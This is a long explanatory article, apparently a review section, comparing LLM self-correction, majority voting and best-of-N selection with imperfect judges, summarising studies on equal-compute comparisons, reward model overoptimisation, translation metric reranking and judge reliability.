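If revision stops once an answer is correct, no correct answer can be changed to a wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall and even random guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so replacing each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with up to two different random guesses from the other four would fix half of them on average and raise accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's self-critique scored only 1.8 points higher than random guessing would.

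Without the help, the models often changed correct answers to wrong ones. One GSM8K problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake and changed the figure.

A weak first prompt can also make revision look more effective than it is. One of Self-Refine's tests was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. With that prompt, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues asked for every concept at the start, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The same unclear prompt may explain much of the rise in GPT-4's coverage that Madaan and colleagues reported.

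Huang and colleagues also argued that later studies should compare self-correction with methods that use about as much computing. They tested debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. With nine responses, debate solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems, while a majority vote over nine separate responses solved 88.2%.

### A cost curve for majority voting

Mirzaei made that comparison with three open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei measured the computation each method used by counting the tokens the model generated for a question, including critiques and reflections left out of the final answer.

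Mirzaei tested seven methods, none of which had access to the correct answers. Two methods produced a single solution, one directly and the other after writing a plan. Self-Refine used three rounds of criticism and rewriting. In Reflexion, the model judged its answer and, if it marked the answer wrong, wrote a reflection on the likely mistake and tried again, up to three times. A forced version skipped the judgement and always retried three times. In best-of-N, the model chose among eight of its own solutions, and in debate, three copies of the model exchanged answers. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the 7B model: the single solution without a plan, Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-N.

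For the majority vote, Mirzaei had the model write 16 separate solutions to each question. To estimate how accurate a vote over four solutions would be, a program drew four of the 16 at random, took the most common answer, and recorded whether it was right and how many tokens the four solutions contained. It averaged 200 such draws, then did the same for other vote sizes from one to 16. Plotting accuracy against tokens and joining the points with straight lines gives a curve, so any method can be compared with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

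On GSM8K, for example, a single attempt by the 3B model averaged 300 tokens, while Self-Refine averaged 1,436, equivalent to 4.8 attempts. Self-Refine makes seven calls to the model, but the prompt asks for a brief critique, so counting calls would have overstated how much computing it used. At 4.8 attempts, the vote has an accuracy of 88.1% on the curve between four and six attempts, compared with 83.3% for Self-Refine.

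### What the extra tokens bought

In 36 comparisons, no method did significantly better than a majority vote using the same amount of computing. In ten, the method did significantly worse, and the other 26 showed no reliable difference. Forced Reflexion accounted for four of the ten losses, and Self-Refine and best-of-N for three each. These counts are corrected for testing several methods on each combination of model and benchmark. A stricter correction for all 36 comparisons leaves two significant losses, both on MATH-500, by best-of-N with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model.

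With 150 questions, the typical comparison could detect only differences of about five or six points, so a lack of significance does not prove that two methods are equally good. For Self-Refine, however, the intervals leave almost no room for an advantage. The differences below come from unrounded scores:

| Model and benchmark | Single greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote at Self-Refine's cost | Difference from vote, with 95% interval |
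|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

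A greedy answer is one in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as greedy answers in five of the six settings and less accurate in the sixth, while using about five to six times as many tokens. In those five settings, the vote beat Self-Refine because it used as many tokens as Self-Refine but improved on greedy accuracy.

The five exact ties are still surprising. Corrections and new mistakes could have cancelled out, but they are unlikely to have done so five times, so the models probably changed very few answers. A scoring error is also possible, since Mirzaei had earlier found one that gave best-of-N credit for the most common answer instead of the model's choice. Mirzaei released every generated output, so anyone can count the corrections and new mistakes.

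With Reflexion, the 1.5B model marked all 300 of its answers correct, although about a quarter of those on GSM8K and more than half of those on MATH-500 were wrong. It therefore never retried, a failure that accuracy alone would have hidden. Because writing one solution and a short verdict took little compute, it landed slightly above the compute curve on both benchmarks. The forced version, which did retry, landed 5.0 and 9.0 points below the curve. The 3B model retried without being forced, on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions.

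Some of the vote's advantage on MATH-500 comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off long solutions. This hurts a method that ends with a single answer more than a vote, which can still use the attempts that finished. On the 109 questions that every method finished with the 7B model, Self-Refine trailed the vote by 4.5 points instead of 6.3, and the difference was no longer significant. The limit cannot explain the results on GSM8K, where every response contained a readable answer and Self-Refine still trailed the vote with all three models.

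Counting only generated tokens also favours revision, because a model must reread its draft before criticising it. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) treat reading and writing as drawing on one fixed window of tokens. If W is the size of the window, q the length of the question, m the length of the draft and c a small overhead, the room left for reasoning is:

g = W − q − m − c

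In a 1,000-token window with a 100-token question and 50 tokens of overhead, a fresh attempt has 850 tokens for reasoning. A model revising a 300-token draft has only 550, because it must also read the draft. It also ends with one answer, so it can't benefit from a vote. Nguyen and colleagues' largest test was of debate, which uses tokens for reading in the same way. Across five open models and four tasks, majority voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. The gap nearly disappeared when the window was large, so the tokens used for reading matter most when the window is small.

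### Why a vote stops improving

Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two attempts, Nguyen and colleagues' model says that n attempts are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

If the correlation between attempts is 0.2, eight attempts are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, 16 are equivalent to 4, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 5. More votes help only when the correct answer is more likely than the most common wrong one. Otherwise, they make the wrong answer more likely to win.

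Mirzaei's curves flatten similarly. On MATH-500, the 7B model solved 67.9% of problems with one attempt, 73.7% with about as much computation as eight attempts, and 74.4% with 16 attempts. Beyond some point, a different use of the tokens might do better, which is the idea behind *Refining Over Resampling*. The paper grouped solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by how similar their reasoning was. Increasing the attempts from two to 32 raised the average number of distinct approaches only from about 1.2 to 2.5.

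### Refining eight answers before the vote

Instead of drawing more attempts, *Refining Over Resampling* improves the ones it has. The model writes eight solutions. In each of four rounds, it continues or rewrites each solution, criticises the result and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final answers decides. This beat a plain vote over eight attempts in most tests, including on MATH-500 with all four models:

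| Model | Plain vote over eight | Vote after refinement | Computation compared with the plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 58.0% | About 34 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 56.2% | About 23 times |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2% | 65.8% | About 21 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 81.6% | About 6 times |

The ratios in the last column are estimates. They are based on the study's figures for how much more computation refinement used than a single greedy answer and than the plain vote, and they assume that eight attempts use eight times as much computation as one. The refined procedure makes 104 calls to the model, while the plain vote makes eight. *Refining Over Resampling* acknowledges that this is not an equal-budget comparison. Its reported gains per unit of extra computation don't make the comparison equal, because no one ran the plain vote with the same amount of computation.

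So *Refining Over Resampling* does not contradict Mirzaei's study. The models are of similar size, but Mirzaei matched total computation, while the later study matched only the number of initial attempts. Mirzaei also stopped at 16 attempts and refined one solution, whereas the later study refined eight and then voted. If a plain vote gains almost nothing beyond 16 attempts, refinement could well be the better use of much more computation. Testing this would take a vote over roughly 50 attempts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 270 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

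The test sets vary a good deal in size. On MATH-500, the 2.6-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is about 13 problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so that model's rise from 6.7% to 16.7% on the 2025 set is a rise from two problems solved by the vote to five, and a single greedy attempt had already solved four. AMC, an easier competition, has 40 problems. With eight attempts, Ministral-8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% there after two, three, four and five rounds of refinement. It therefore solved four fewer problems with the third round and three more with the fourth, which looks like noise. The scores have no confidence intervals. In Mirzaei's tests, the intervals were several points wide even though each question was worth only two thirds of a point.

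#### How much the critique contributed

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had the largest gain, rewriting and correcting answers without a critique accounted for 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained over the plain vote on MATH-500. Accuracy was 55.6% without the critique step and 58.0% with it. The critique therefore added about 12 correct answers out of 500, and it required an extra call to the model in every round. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it added about six correct answers.

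The study's example of a successful critique contains a false criticism. The problem is about an isosceles triangle, and the correct answer is 28°. The solution already gave 28° before the critique, which added a right angle that isn't in the problem and proposed an equation that would make the answer −34°. The rewrite didn't use that equation and reached 28° again, but by treating the wrong pair of angles as equal. Of the eight attempts at this problem, five ended with the right answer. Another was right after the second and third rounds but wrong after the fourth. The vote still produced 28°, so it kept a bad revision from changing the final answer, as it would have with a bad first attempt.

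The 1.5B model's starting accuracy is also suspiciously low. Its single greedy answers were right on 26.2% of MATH-500, while the 1.5B model in Mirzaei's study scored 47.3% on a sample of the same benchmark and 55.8% with a vote over 16 attempts. Mirzaei used the version trained to follow instructions, and *Refining Over Resampling* appears to have used the one without that training. Part of the large gain may therefore come from fixing the format of the answers.

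### Repaired formatting that looks like corrected reasoning

*The Calibration Floor*, in which Chen and colleagues separated changes of answer from changes of readability, shows how large this effect can be in mathematics. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = change where both answers were readable + correct answers that became readable − correct answers that became unreadable

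Only the first part can show a model replacing one stated answer with a better one. In these tests, no correct answer became unreadable, so the first two parts account for the whole change, apart from rounding:

| Model and benchmark | Total change, in points | Both answers readable | Became readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | +8.5 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
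| Gemma-4-12B, MATH | +3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | +1.0 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, GSM8K | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.7 |

Revision made no net difference on the problems where the 9B model stated an answer both before and after revision, although the model would be credited in a standard report with correcting a tenth of its answers.

These gains are real in the sense that a finished solution is worth more to a user than one that stops halfway, but there are ways to get them with less computation. In an exploratory test on GSM8K, Chen and colleagues took unreadable first answers by the 4B model and had it continue from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". This produced the correct answer 63.5% of the time, compared with about 19% for two full rounds of revision.

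Formatting can also make revision look harmful. Chen and colleagues tried another group's published prompts, which told the model to put its answer between pairs of hash signs. Qwen models use the same signs for headings, and the grading program sometimes misread one as the other. The 9B model's accuracy seemed to fall from 89.5% to 85.5% when it reconsidered its answers, then partly recovered after a further prompt. The readable answers were no less accurate overall. Some of the losses in the 2023 experiments might have a similar cause.

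One weakness of the split is that revision affects which answers are readable both times. If a model left a problem unfinished and then solved it during revision, the method would count this as a repair of format. The method is therefore better at identifying gains that don't prove improved reasoning than at proving that no reasoning improved.

### Tasks that reward a second look

Mathematics answers are often hard to check without solving the problem again. Stav and colleagues looked for tasks where checking is easier. The clearest case was the logical formulas on which Claude Haiku 4.5 did so well. Across five models, a second pass removed an average of 66% of the errors on these formulas and turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the formulas.

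They also compared 23 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easy each task's answers were to check and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from revision correlated with both ease of checking (0.65) and amount of reasoning (0.54). Accuracy rose by 12.7 points on calculations with times and dates and by 6.1 on multistep arithmetic, but fell by 4.3 on film recommendations, which had low ratings on both measures. One exception was logic puzzles of the "who owns the zebra" type, which gained the most, 16.2 points, although their answers were rated harder to check than those of most other tasks.

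This is good evidence about where to try revision, but it doesn't show that revision is the best use of the tokens, because Stav and colleagues didn't test voting or repeated attempts. For logical formulas, the obvious alternative is to keep sampling until a solution passes a short program that can check it almost instantly, which takes even less computing than a vote. The revision prompt also told the model to go through the formula clause by clause, while the first prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied every clause. Huang and colleagues would have put the more detailed instruction in the first prompt too.

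### What small models leave open

Mirzaei's results give users of small open models a good reason to prefer voting when questions have short, checkable answers. They are much weaker evidence about the most capable models available, because the largest model tested was 7B and the trend up to that size is unclear. As the models grew, Self-Refine's deficit on GSM8K shrank from 6.3 to 3.6 points, but voting also had less room to improve there. On MATH-500, the deficit was the same for the largest model as for the smallest.

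Revision and voting may both help less with models trained to reason at length. Such a model may already check and correct itself before it gives a first answer, which would leave less for a separate revision to fix. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without a written chain of reasoning. Going from one attempt to eight seemed to help about three times as much without the reasoning. With it, the models made fewer errors for a vote to correct, and the remaining errors fell more often on the same wrong answer.

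The few results from larger models are inconclusive. Revision raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the open-ended tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard by only 1.4 points, from 80.9%. Stav and colleagues think that strong models may have less left to correct. Chen and colleagues also tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. Its score on MATH rose by 15.5 points after revision, but 38% of its first answers were unreadable, and there was no net gain among the answers that were readable both times. The gain therefore reflects the token limit more than the model's ability to correct itself.

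Revision can also follow voting. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tests when further reasoning, a computer program or a different model should overrule the majority answer. With three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, methods with similar gains in accuracy could differ in how many correct answers they replaced with wrong ones. A second model could improve on a weaker model's vote, but the study did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

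A fair test of a frontier model would need problems that are hard enough to leave room for improvement and have answers a program can match. It would also need a token limit that rarely cuts off an answer and a measure of compute that includes the model's hidden reasoning. Majority voting can't be used for essays and proofs, so self-critique is compared there with weaker alternatives, such as picking one attempt at random.

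## Choosing the best of several answers with an imperfect judge

Essays and translations can't be chosen by majority vote, so a judge has to pick one of the candidates, and nearly every judge makes mistakes. Picking the highest-scoring answer selects partly for quality and partly for mistakes in the answer's favour, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. With some kinds of mistake, choosing among more candidates produces a worse answer.

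### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to one question follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A judge sees each answer's quality imperfectly:

score = quality + error

The error is also normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and is independent of the answer's quality. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average about 1.42 × 1.41, or 2.0, above the mean.

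The winner's quality is lower, because a high score is partly luck:

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here only half of the winner's lead in score reflects better quality, so the winner is about 1.0 better than an average answer. A perfect judge would have found an answer 1.42 better, so this judge gets 71% of the possible gain. In this model, that percentage equals the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same question. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 would get 30% of the possible gain, however many candidates it had.

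In this model, adding candidates never lowers expected quality, because it can only raise the winning score, and expected quality rises linearly with that score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula for normal errors and show that it holds approximately for errors within a small fixed range. They point out that quality fell in their experiments, so real judges must make other kinds of error.

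If a few of the judge's errors are enormous, the highest of many scores usually belongs to an answer that the judge greatly overrated, and the winner's quality falls back towards the average. It doesn't fall below the average as long as the errors are independent of quality, because a better answer still has a better chance of winning. The winner can be worse than a random pick only if the judge rewards something harmful, like the invented anecdotes in the college essays.

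Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that makes it 2 points worse than average, and the judge always gives it the top score. The other answers follow the first model. The average results are:

| Candidates | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's quality, random errors only | Winner's quality, with the rewarded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
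| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −2.00 |

Only about 8% of batches of eight answers contain the flaw, so it does little damage in batches of that size. Nearly half of the batches of 64 contain it, and the judge's choice is then slightly worse than an average answer. An ordinary test of the judge would hardly detect the problem, because only 2% of random pairs include a flawed answer.

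### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this rise and fall, but paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its verdicts. A small model then picked the best of N new answers, and the large model scored the pick. By the large model's standard, the picks improved at first and later got worse, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. They found that this formula fitted the results:

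d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)

The quantity d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection moves the output away from what the model would normally write. It is 1.1 for eight candidates and 2.4 for 1,000. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

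Quality peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The decline is gradual because d grows very slowly with N. If quality peaked at about 150 candidates, losing the whole gain would take about 24 million candidates. Quality falls much faster in the table above because its flawed answers always win. Someone who picks the best of four or eight answers may never reach the falling part of Gao and colleagues' curve unless the judge is very poor, but the winning score will still be too high.

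The experiment uses the large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. If the large and small models both overvalue long answers, for example, picking longer ones would count as an improvement. If people judged the answers instead, quality might peak earlier.

#### What the 2026 re-examination changes

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data the small models learned from, but found no clean rule for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one:

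greatest gain in quality ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, and K, the amount of selection, is d squared. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further selection gains little. K grows with the log of N, the number of candidates, so the useful number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to M. The gain in quality grows far more slowly, with √(log M). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and a further 500-fold increase would raise it by only 0.79.

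In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and the judges had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each judge chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest judge, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fits better. The formula fit significantly better for the larger judges. Overall, the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the square root.

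The larger datasets contained more prompts as well as more comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of questions.

In practice, no single number of candidates is safe for every judge, because a judge trained on more comparisons can support choosing from more candidates. The theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why quality falls. To prove that the ceiling can nearly be reached, Aouad and colleagues use a judge whose scores are the best possible estimates from its data. With such a judge, the winning answer's expected quality equals its score, so adding candidates never lowers expected quality. Quality falls only if the judge has learned the wrong patterns from its data, as the small reward models presumably did.

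### Translation metrics that accepted the wrong year

Translation researchers have long documented specific errors that reranking selects. In Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, a system wrote 100 translations of each news sentence from German to English or English to German. A program used an automatic metric to measure each translation's average similarity to the others, and kept the one with the highest score. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a kind of reranking in which the other candidates replace a human reference translation.

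One of the metrics was COMET, a neural network whose scores generally agree well with human ratings. From the translations of a sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, it picked one that said 1980. In another sentence, it picked a version that misspelled the name of the Algerian president. The right numbers and names usually appeared in most of the candidates, so the translation system wasn't to blame. Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand how many numbers were really wrong in the chosen translations:

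| Metric used to choose | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU, which counts matching word sequences | 4.4% |
| chrF++, which also counts matching characters | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The worst of the four had been trained on detailed error markings of the kind professional translators make. Training the 2020 version on extra examples with wrong numbers and names reduced the weakness but didn't remove it.

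An earlier test had missed most of this. COMET usually scored a correct human translation higher than a copy with the numbers swapped. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, and a metric that gives too little weight to numbers can score a smooth sentence with the wrong year above a clumsy one with the right year.

#### What human raters found

Researchers knew that a metric would give inflated scores to translations selected with it, and some assumed that scoring them with a different metric would solve this. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested that assumption with human raters. The team generated 128 translations of each passage with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. Raters then marked errors in the chosen translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, including English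 to Swahili and Chinese to English.

Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally beat Gemini's greedy translation. In four cases, the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, even though they scored significantly better on other neural metrics. This directly supports the earlier doubt about using a second automated reviewer to confirm a first one's scores.

The losses were mainly in accuracy. For Chinese user reviews translated into English, choosing translations with a metric called MetricX reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one Chinese sentence, a seller replies that an item has not been sent yet and could go out that afternoon. MetricX and a version of COMET both picked a fluent translation in which the seller didn't have the item in stock.

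In earlier human evaluations, raters had preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older systems' translations were less fluent, so selection could improve them more. By 2024, raters preferred Gemini's greedy translations even to the human references, and there was less clumsy prose to filter out with a metric.

Combining metrics did help. The most successful method ranked all 128 candidates by each of several metrics and kept the one with the best average rank. Raters found its choices significantly better than the greedy translations overall, and the best of any method in five of the six language pairs. Only one person rated each passage, but the same person rated every version of it, which makes the comparison fairer.

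The simple model suggests why this works. Averaging four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the quality of the answer chosen from eight from 1.0 to 1.27. Errors the judges share don't average out, so metrics built in different ways should combine better than several versions of COMET.

### A judge can rank questions well and answers badly

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted ones over a large set of questions and answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a respectable correlation can say very little about how well the judge will choose. A small invented example makes the reason clear. A judge scores three answers to each of three questions:

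| Question | True quality of the three answers | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

The correlation between score and quality across all nine answers is 0.80 because the judge correctly scores answers to the easy question higher than answers to the hard one. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same question, and within each question this judge ranks the answers in reverse order of quality, so it always picks the worst one.

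Landesberg measures the value of a judge's choices by recovery:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best answer − quality of random pick)

Recovery is 0% for a judge that chooses at random and 100% for one that always finds the best answer. In the example, the judge's picks average 4, random picks average 5 and the best answers average 6, so recovery is −100%.

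The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing, and its recovery was 21.0%.

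Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. These figures imply that agreement on how to rank answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest reflects agreement about which prompts got better answers.

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
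|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery is close to the correlation within a prompt, as the simple noise model predicts. This doesn't always hold, since correlations of 0.63 and 0.62 on two other datasets went with recoveries of 86.7% and 49.5%. GPT-5.2's result also shows that the weakness comes from particular judges, not from the method itself. However, Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier dataset and acknowledges that they are only a proxy for quality, so a high recovery may partly mean that a judge shares the preferences behind them.

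The choice of test answers can make a judge look better at picking the best one than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating the four original answers. Rescaling the scores can also raise the overall correlation, but the judge still picks the same answer if the scores stay in the same order.

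#### Ties and direct comparison

As a judge, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. When answers tie for the top score, the choice between them is random. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the pick is 0.74.

Asking which of two answers is better removes most of the ties that occur when each is scored separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures include 500 very easy pairs. When the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison chose correctly 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences that its separate scores did not show.

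The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a stricter test with four answers, in which the judge compared every pair. GPT-4.1 mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6%. Comparing every pair also took about twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% in the main test that the conditions must have differed, and neither result is a safe guide to a new task.

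Scoring each answer several times is another way to break ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close gave most of the improvement with fewer scoring calls.

### Tables and research reports

Landesberg compares a judge's choice with a random pick, but without a judge, most users would keep the first answer. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, compared the judge's choice with the first answer on a task with a fixed answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned images of tables into HTML, then revised its output seven times using feedback from a judge, which was the same model with a different prompt. A program scored each version from 0 to 1 on its similarity to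 the correct table.

The average changes from the first version, for 476 financial tables in FinTabNet and 272 more varied ones in OmniDocBench, were:

| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's favourite, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Judge's favourite, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Random choice of the eight | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Actual best of the eight | +0.019 | +0.026 |

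Better versions existed in both datasets. On OmniDocBench, using the judge achieved 20% to 28% of the possible gain, depending on how the program broke ties. On FinTabNet, keeping the first version would have worked better than using the judge. Breaking ties in favour of the earliest version beat breaking them at random there, but partly because revision tended to make the financial tables worse, so any rule that favours early versions would help.

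On a subset of 75 financial tables, the versions preferred by two stronger judges from other companies, GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model, were also worse on average than the first version. The judges saw only the image and the HTML, but Kim notes that the correct tables follow each dataset's own conventions, for instance about rows that contain only a section label. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable readings of the image.

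Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, produce work that can't be compared with a fixed answer. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore tested judges on planted faults. They had a model introduce one specific fault, such as a claim that the sources didn't support, into an agent's record of its work or its final report. Two annotators confirmed that the fault was in the altered version and not in the original. A judge passed if it scored the original higher.

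The best of 14 judges passed 45.7% of the tests on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports. A tie counted as a failure, so a judge that always gave both versions the same score would pass none of the tests, and rates near 50% don't mean that the judges were guessing. But for reranking, a tie is nearly as bad as an error, because the program may keep the faulty version.

Accuracy fell further when the judge had to find the original among four to seven faulty alternatives, especially for records of the agent's work. Judging individual steps or passages instead of the whole helped a good deal, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate for faults in reports from 32.5% to 56.9%. Wang and colleagues kept each pair identical except for one edit, which makes this a hard test. Separate attempts by a real agent would differ more, and some differences would be easier to see.

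### Judging and counting the same eight answers

For questions with short answers, a program can pick the most common answer without using a judge. In a test separate from the study's equal-budget comparisons, Mirzaei had Qwen2.5 models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The same model then read all eight and chose the one it judged most likely to be correct, while a program took the most common answer. Because both methods used the same solutions, any difference in their results must come from how the answer was chosen.

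| Model and benchmark | One attempt, on average | Model's choice | Most common answer | Choice minus count, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) |
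| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) |

Counting beat the model's own choice by 5.3 to 17.3 points with the two smaller models. With the 7B model, the difference was 1.3 to 2.0 points and not statistically significant, though the intervals include a deficit of up to about five points.

When choosing among eight solutions, the 3B model was slightly less accurate than a single attempt on GSM8K and nearly four points less accurate on MATH-500. The 1.5B model gained only one to three points. It picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time, and the first of eight random attempts is no more likely to be correct than any other.

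Even so, the models picked the most common answer on 63% to 95% of the questions, depending on the setting, so they weren't choosing at random. On the rest, they did worse than a majority vote. A vote also uses information that a judge can easily overlook. If five of eight separate attempts reach 28°, their agreement is evidence for 28° even if a different solution looks more convincing.

Mirzaei tested only one short prompt, and scoring each solution separately with a detailed rubric might do better. Training a model specifically to verify solutions can also help. Mirzaei cites a study in which such a model, with about 7 billion parameters, beat the majority vote. This fits the rest of the evidence on judges, since general-purpose training does little to teach a model the small differences between its own attempts.

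### When reranking works

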